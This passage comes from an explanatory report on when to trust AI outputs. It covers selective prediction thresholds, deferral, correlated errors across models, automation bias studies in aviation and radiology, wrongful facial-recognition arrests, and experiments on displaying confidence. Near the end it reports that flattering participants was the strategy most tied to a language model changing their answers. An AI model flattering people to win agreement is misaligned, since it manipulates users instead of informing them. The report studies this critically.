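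This is the first threshold expressed in different units. Acting on a wrong output leaves the person 1,000 worse off than acting on a right one, and setting it aside leaves her 100 worse off, so $c = 100/1{,}000 = 0.1$ and the cutoff is $1 - c = 0.90$. The rule also gives the best trade-off only when the probabilities are correct. For probabilities that contain errors, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate cutoff for each class. If a bank's model overstates the probability of "will repay" more than that of "will default", the bank could require a higher probability before it accepts a "will repay" prediction.

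Every cutoff has a coverage and a selective risk. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases in which the system gives a prediction, and selective risk as the share of those predictions that are wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cutoff gives the risk-coverage curve.

Model B from the first section shows how to read it. It was right on 792 of 800 outputs at 99% confidence and on 108 of 200 at 54%. With a cutoff between the two, coverage is 80% and risk 1%. Without a cutoff, coverage is 100% and risk 10%. Model A, with 90% confidence in everything, offers no such choice, and the difference shows in the payoffs for 1,000 outputs:

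| Policy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 0 | 0 |
| Check everything | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Act above 0.967, check the rest | 60,000 | 76,800 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores language models by the same logic. At a threshold $\tau$, a right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one costs $\tau$ and an abstention scores zero, so the average score is

$$\text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau)$$

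At $\tau = 0.9$, Model B scores 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 per question if it answers only at 99% confidence, and 0 if it answers every question.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the best possible one. With a perfect confidence signal, a model that is right 90% of the time could cover 90% of cases without an error. At that coverage, Model B must accept half of its 54% outputs, and its accuracy on the accepted cases falls to 94%. Rabanser and Papernot find that recalibration rarely narrows this gap, because it hardly ever changes the ranking of the cases. Where the outcome is partly chance, as with loans, no signal can close the gap.

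### Equal accuracy, different high-confidence answers

In October 2026, Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionPivot*, tested 40 decision models, which choose among fixed options. The main test has 7,800 generated cases with computed answers, such as whether a booking clashes with another. Two of the models were almost equally accurate:

| | Kev 27B | JEV-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 70.6% | 70.3% |
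| Cases with confidence of 0.90 or more | 34.1% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on those cases | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Coverage at 5% error | 35.2% | 34.8% |

With the payoffs used above, a person who can't check outputs and acts whenever confidence reaches 0.90 would gain 38 per action with Kev 27B and lose 11 with JEV-27B, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show.

Coverage at 5% error is the largest share of cases a user could accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping errors among them to 5%. The two models have nearly the same coverage, so their confidence seems to separate right from wrong answers about equally well, and JEV-27B mainly needs a higher cutoff. Both figures are far below the roughly 74% that a perfect signal would allow. They are also optimistic, because Zhuang and colleagues used the correct answers to find the best cutoff for each of 13 task types. A user has to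 set the cutoff beforehand, using separate cases with known answers.

### Handing the case to someone else

When a model abstains, someone else often has to decide. Deferral means passing the case to a person or a slower system, usually when the model's confidence is low. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) cites earlier work showing that deferring based on confidence alone can be a poor rule, because the model's confidence doesn't measure how good the next decider is.

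Suppose a colleague would be right with probability $h$, asking her costs $d$, and whoever decides then acts. Deferring is better when

$$(h - p)(B + C) > d$$

With $d = 30$, deferring is worthwhile only if the colleague's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than 3 percentage points. The comparison should use her accuracy on the deferred cases, which are probably harder than her usual ones. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and she has a 65% chance, deferring makes things worse. Both are below the 90% threshold, so neither should act without more evidence.

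One model in DecisionPivot, SL-27B AutoThink, answers immediately when its confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise reasons in writing first. It got 94.0% of the generated cases right, compared with 86.4% for a version that always answers immediately. On 35 public test sets, it reasoned in writing on roughly two thirds of the cases but scored no better than that version (58.9 against 59.4). Zhuang and colleagues developed both versions, so an independent test would be useful.

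A chatbot user mostly depends on the model to decline questions when it should, and more capable models aren't reliably better at this. Lei and colleagues gave 20 language models 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have declined, for example because they rest on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly than GPT-5 did (75% versus 61%) but declined fewer of the questions it should have declined (62% versus 80%). Switching on reasoning in four models raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points but lowered correct refusals by 9 to 24 points. Lei and colleagues also combined the results into a single score, which deserves less weight than these figures because it relies on language models' estimates of how bad different errors are.

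### Checks for someone who sees only the output

Someone without access to the model can still get a better idea of $p$. They can check the inputs first, because the model takes them as given. If a clerk left a zero off an applicant's salary, the risk score doesn't apply to that applicant, however confident the model is. A patient can reread her question to see whether she mentioned the other drugs she takes.

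She can then ask whether her case resembles those the developer tested the model on. A model's good record with adults, for example, is weak evidence that it will be right about a child. Similarly, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict the scores that language models would get on tests nobody has run. They rate the reliability of each prediction by how many similar models and tests have known scores and by how much several prediction methods disagree.

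The confidence signal's own record on the task is better evidence than its reputation, but a record of only ten correct answers is weak evidence. To be 95% sure that high-confidence outputs are right more than 96.7% of the time, a person needs to see about 90 correct in a row.

Some outputs contain a claim that anyone can verify, such as a citation or a sum. In one DecisionPivot case, a product costs 476.80 kronor, and the price plus shipping must be less than 500.84. The answer is yes if shipping is 24.03 and no if it is 24.05. Perplexity Decider, one of the better models in the test, gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. A user could find the right answer with one addition, though few real checks are this easy and conclusive.

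### Asking the same model again

Repeating the question also takes little effort, but it can miss many errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 people on a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall, and high agreement raised that only to 52%. GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with 28% wrong at the same level of agreement. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but a smaller test of three newer Claude models suggested a similar pattern.

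Agreement is misleading when the votes concentrate on one wrong answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that if a model's errors spread evenly over three wrong answers, no wrong answer can lead with more than a third of the votes. Real errors were more concentrated. At their typical spread, an answer needed 67% to 75% of the votes to rule out an error, and a systematic misreading can give a wrong answer every vote.

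Changing how a question is presented is more useful than repeating it. Ding found that part of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the answer options, which a user can shuffle. When Zhuang and colleagues had cases rewritten as e-mails, tickets or memos without altering any facts, 6% to 21% of predictions changed, depending on the model.

She can also ask about the opposite claim in a new chat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and she can see this without knowing the right answer. But the check can't catch a model that accepts only the false claim, because its answers are consistent. When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, both also accepted its opposite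 in 30% to 78% of cases, so the check misses a good share of the errors.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model is a limited check because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a test in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

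Some of these shared mistakes may count as mistakes only because the test is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and found that in some cases the test was at fault. But faulty tests can't explain most of the pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors on estimation questions. An audit flagged only 5.5% of the reference answers as doubtful, and removing them made little difference to the errors the models shared.

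In the same study, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from one model and at 0.59 between different models, which is a reason to check an answer with a different model rather than ask the same one again. People are still far more independent of one another than models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

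What does this do to the value of agreement? If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues use error rates of 10% and 5% as an example. Applied to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong models necessarily agree, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
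|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 97.5% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 96.9% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 94.7% |

If two models' errors are independent, their agreement is more than enough to justify acting without a check at the 0.967 threshold. If the errors have a correlation of 0.26 or 0.36, agreement is only just enough. At the maximum correlation it isn't enough, because the second model's agreement adds nothing to the better model's own accuracy of 95%.

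The two middle values are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with probes of 15 open models, 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim, because the models' accuracy mattered at least as much as their independence. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false.

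Asking many models doesn't solve the problem either. In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, a majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, which put it at a slight disadvantage. But Chen, using up to 67 models, also found that combining models rarely beat using the best one alone. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, so no vote could have produced the right answer to those.

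Agreement between models is better evidence that an answer is correct when the models are strong and the task suits them. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 530 mathematics problems. On 198 GPQA science questions, they did so 6 times, which is 3% of all the questions and a larger share of those on which they agreed. In one of the six, all four models computed an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer gave the energy per gram. A fifth model might well have agreed with them, but a person could have caught the error by comparing the units in the answer with those in the question.

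## How often do people follow outputs that are wrong?

The payoff rules in the previous section assume that people will check an output when a mistake would be serious enough, but in experiments many don't. When researchers deliberately give wrong advice, people follow it in anywhere from less than a tenth to about four fifths of cases, depending on the task, the people and how the researchers count.

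### From cockpits to chatbots

Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than people who didn't. Some made errors of commission, following the computer's recommendation even though other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Others made errors of omission, missing a problem because the computer hadn't pointed it out. In another experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced the power.

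Researchers call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both automation bias and complacency, the tendency to rely on a system, to how people divide their attention.

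A chatbot user can make both errors. A patient who takes too high a dose because a chatbot recommended it makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if the chatbot leaves out a dangerous interaction with her other drugs and she doesn't look any further. The recent experiments described below measure commission because it is easy to plant a wrong answer and count who accepts it. They probably miss part of the problem as a result.

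### Right advice, wrong advice and no advice

The share of wrong advice that people follow is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they judge AI output. Someone who accepts every output will follow all the wrong ones, but also all the right ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test must measure both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone. What people would have done without advice also matters, since they might have made the same mistake.

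Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

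| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it when they consulted it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy with access to the chatbot | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy of the group without a chatbot | 45.8% | 45.8% |

People followed the wrong answer about 80% of the time, but this overstates the harm, because people working alone also got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Access to wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all puzzles, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If those who opened it would otherwise have been as accurate as the group without a chatbot, their accuracy fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. On that assumption, about 27 of every 100 people who got a wrong answer from the chat were wrong because of it.

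The same figures show how good a chatbot has to be before access to it helps. If it is right in a share $r$ of cases and people treat its answers as they did here, their accuracy beats 45.8% when

$$71.0\,r + 31.5\,(1-r) > 45.8$$

which means $r > 0.36$. Even a chatbot that is wrong half the time would raise accuracy to about 51%. This low bar applies only to puzzles that most people get wrong, and it treats all mistakes as equally costly. On a task that people do well alone, or where acting on a mistake costs nine times what a right answer gains, a chatbot would have to be far better. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but they accept, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), that deferring can be rational where the AI is simply more accurate.

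Confidence rose more than accuracy did. Participants with access to the chatbot were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for those without it. The number of wrong answers they had received made no significant difference to their confidence.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Many experiments force people to choose an answer, so they can't show whether AI makes people less willing to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. The researchers chose them because their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

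In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used recorded answers. In the fifth, the model's answer appeared automatically. The table shows how often people declined to answer when there was no penalty for mistakes.

| Study | People in the study | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
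|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered 9.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Access to AI therefore replaced a right answer with a wrong one on roughly 18 of every 100 questions. Confidence, which only Study 2 measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

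The last three studies also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, the payments had no significant effect on how often people declined. In Study 3, where people saw a reminder of the payments before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. People also asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), and their accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%.

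With payments in Study 3, people with AI answered 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, so they still lost 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question.

The advice was wrong by design, so these results measure how susceptible people are to bad advice, not whether using AI makes them less accurate overall. Some stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, though all three that the researchers checked failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had little way of knowing that. With the payments, anyone who expected the chatbot to be right more than half the time had good reason to answer, and without them guessing carried no penalty.

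The confidence ratings are harder to explain away, as are the right answers that people gave up. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it remains untested whether people would abstain just as rarely with an AI that is usually right.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

Professionals also follow wrong outputs within their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

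| Experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so it doesn't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product a hospital would buy.

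*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that more advanced training also markedly reduced automation bias. In this experiment, 20 radiology residents at two levels of training read written case descriptions instead of images. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants.

A real tool that is mostly right can still improve accuracy overall. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), AI assistance raised the accuracy of senior residents from 76.1% to 80.4%. For consultants, the change from 82.3% to 83.9% was not statistically significant. These averages don't measure how many wrong suggestions the doctors accepted, which could have led them to miss some cancers even where overall accuracy rose.

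### An arrest after a facial recognition match

In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of check fraud after facial recognition software matched his face to the suspect's. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky. According to his complaint, the detective relied on the match alone, although the department's policy treats a match as only a lead. A federal judge let the case proceed in November 2026, but no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

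If they are, the detective never checked Osorio's whereabouts at the time, which later cleared him. Comparing the two faces again would not have been a good substitute. The software searches a database for faces that resemble the one in the image, so an innocent person it picks out will usually look like the suspect. A useful check has to use evidence other than the face, such as a phone record, a witness or a link to the bank account.

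CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who spent six months in jail and alleges that police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence. These cases show that over-reliance can have severe consequences, but not how often officers follow false matches, because they leave out the false matches that officers caught and any wrongful arrests that never came to light.

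### Rejecting outputs that are right

People also reject good advice. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for advice from an algorithm over the same advice from a person. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as responses to different circumstances.

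Rejecting a correct output can be just as deadly as following a wrong one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the US warship Vincennes shot down in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

One experiment compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could verify the right answer from the picture, the public switched to the AI's answer an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%.

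Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. Among the public, the rates were 45.1% of rounds for rejecting right advice and 9.0% for following wrong advice. Among cadets, they were 44.4% and 3.9%. But the 45.1% probably overstates aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, yet the 1,592 rounds they report for the public are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580). The cadets' total matches just as closely. If the count does include all of those rounds, many of the "rejections" came from people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

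Other evidence of under-reliance is stronger. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without time pressure rejected about 20% of the correct answers they had requested from the chatbot.

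In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. The readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI and 85.0% with a human first reader because the AI raised more false alarms, so the readers' scepticism only partly made up for its weaker first opinions.

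### A record of past accuracy

People can learn to distrust a bad assistant if they find out when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five difficult two-choice questions with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

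An earlier group had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing, so participants could hardly judge the advice by its content. Earlier research on human advisers found that people can sometimes adapt without feedback, for example when the adviser is much less accurate than they are. This is usually harder for a patient, who can't easily recognize a wrong diagnosis and may not find out for months, if ever.

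Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Relying more on a better aid is reasonable, and people may make fewer mistakes overall, but they are then more likely to miss the aid's rare errors.

### Workload, expertise and wording

Evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which time limits increased reliance on automation and another in which they reduced it. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy without the chatbot fell from 47% to 33%, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%).

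The effort of correcting an output also seems to matter. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Both findings are what we would expect given the effort of checking, discussed in the previous section, but they don't establish that people weigh that effort correctly.

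The radiologists' results suggest that expertise reduces over-reliance, but the cause isn't always clear. West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public sample and were better at identifying aircraft, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52%. The gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both differences. They suggest that military training explains the gap, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

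In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a reasoning test followed them less. When a later experiment added payment for right answers and immediate feedback, people rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% without them, and followed right advice slightly more often. The experiment didn't test payment and feedback separately, but payment alone had a much smaller effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' studies, which suggests that feedback was important.

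Many researchers suspect that fluent, confident wording makes wrong answers more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that conversations with a language model changed people's answers substantially more often than a bare statement of the assistant's recommendation. Participants also followed language models more often than human advisers (83% of the time versus 65%). These results don't show whether the fluent wording persuaded people, because a conversation also offers reasons and replies to objections. In the transcripts, flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with success.

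## Does showing confidence or explanations help people rely on the right outputs?

A display that marks doubtful outputs could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. In experiments, people follow an output more often when the display shows high confidence, but their decisions improve much less, and often not at all. Showing a list of possible answers has worked best so far.

### A percentage next to the prediction

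Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 participants to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Half of the participants also saw how often the model was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". Participants earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

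Participants who saw the model's confidence chose the model more often when that confidence was above 80%, as the researchers had hoped. Those who didn't see it chose the model about equally often at all confidence levels. However, seeing the confidence did not make participants' final answers significantly more accurate. With only nine people in each of the eight versions of the experiment, a small gain could have gone undetected.

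The researchers attribute this to people and the model finding the same cases hard. The model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. On high-confidence cases the two rarely disagreed, so following the model more often changed few answers. On low-confidence cases, people's own judgement was no more reliable than the model's.

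Suppose a model is right on 90% of its high-confidence cases and 60% of its low-confidence cases, with equal numbers of each. Two people are each right 65% of the time without the model.

| | High-confidence cases | Low-confidence cases | Best policy | Accuracy with that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who finds the same cases hard | 80% | 50% | Always follow the model | 75% |
| Person who does equally well on all cases | 65% | 65% | Follow the model only when it is confident | 77.5% |

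The first person should follow the model every time, so the confidence figure shouldn't change any of her answers. The second person should use the figure, but gains only 2.5 percentage points over always following the model. A confidence figure can improve on always following the model only if it identifies cases where the person is more likely to be right than the model.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to create such cases by telling some participants that the model didn't use people's marital status, which the participants could see. This made no significant difference. The model without marital status was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on ordinary test data), so knowing it gave participants little advantage.

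Showing uncertainty can also make people less confident in their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study of software for planning nurses' shifts, participants were less confident with the uncertainty display than without it. Lower confidence is an improvement only if it leads people to check the decisions that need checking.

### Percentages that are too high or too low

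In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores don't match its accuracy. They had 126 people guess which of three cities a photograph came from, see an AI's suggestion and confidence score, and then give a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

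People followed wrong advice more often when the AI was overconfident (41%, against 28% when its confidence matched its accuracy), and rejected right advice more often when it was underconfident. Their accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, compared with 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

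In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three quarters then recognized the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its correct advice. Their results were no better overall.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, are more optimistic about feedback. Their 200 participants judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour among moving dots, and learned after each judgement whether they were right. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with the other two versions in which higher confidence meant that the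 AI was more likely to be right. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

This signal was unusually easy to learn from. With the settings Li and Steyvers report, the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.998, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for the decision models described earlier that checked texts for hallucinations. Someone who meets many exceptions, or who finds out weeks later whether an output was right, will probably learn far more slowly.

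Improving the calibration of a displayed score may also have no visible effect on people's trust or decisions. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues had 150 people decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 decide whether to approve loans. Recalibration reduced the model's expected calibration error from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans. People trusted the recalibrated model no more than the original, and their decisions followed its predictions about as closely.

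Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the numbers for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. To convey a true 79%, the display has to show about 90%. With this correction added to recalibration, decisions followed the predictions more closely in both tasks, but the researchers didn't measure whether the decisions were better. The corrected figure would also mislead a loan officer who compares it with a fixed threshold, because it no longer matches how often applicants repay.

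They cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstated confidence made people's final answers more accurate. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, but both make sense if inflated figures can help people who would otherwise reject too much good advice and harm people who already follow too much bad advice.

### Confidence that fits the person's own

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites an experiment in which displayed confidence helped people whether or not it was calibrated. The computer scientists Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez offer one explanation, arguing that a perfectly calibrated confidence figure can still mislead someone who combines it with her own impression of the case.

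Suppose a bank's model gives some applicants a 60% chance of repaying and others 70%, and both figures match the records. A loan officer also interviews each applicant and feels confident about half of them. But smooth talkers impress her too easily, and the applicants she feels confident about repay less often than the others.

| Share who repay | Officer unsure | Officer confident |
|---|---|---|
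| Model's figure is 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Model's figure is 70% | 85% | 55% |

The officer would naturally prefer an applicant with a 70% score who impressed her to one with a 60% score who didn't. Yet only 55% of the first kind repay, compared with 75% of the second. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the problem by the largest such reversal. If $a$ is the model's confidence, $h$ the person's own and $Y = 1$ means that the applicant repays, the alignment error is

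$$\max_{a \le a',\; h \le h'} \bigl[\,P(Y=1 \mid a, h) - P(Y=1 \mid a', h')\,\bigr]$$

Here it is 30 percentage points. To remove it, the bank could multicalibrate the model on the officer's confidence, making its figures correct separately for applicants she is unsure about and applicants she is confident about. The display would then show 75% instead of 60% for an applicant she was unsure about.

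Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated confidence that the drawn card was red and could change their guess. For one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that piles looked as if they had less red when they had more than the AI's confidence implied, and vice versa.

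This misfit made the AI less useful. Among people whose first guess was the worse one, those in the two groups with a better fit switched to the better guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Multicalibrating the AI's figures on participants' own confidence lowered the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points.

The researchers created the misfit on purpose, so we can't tell from the game how often it occurs in real work. Their earlier paper, *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), did find it in data from experiments on art, sarcasm and census records. The remedy also needs a lot of preparation. For many loans, a bank's officers would have to record their own confidence before seeing the score, and the bank would later have to learn each loan's outcome.

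### Hedges and longer answers

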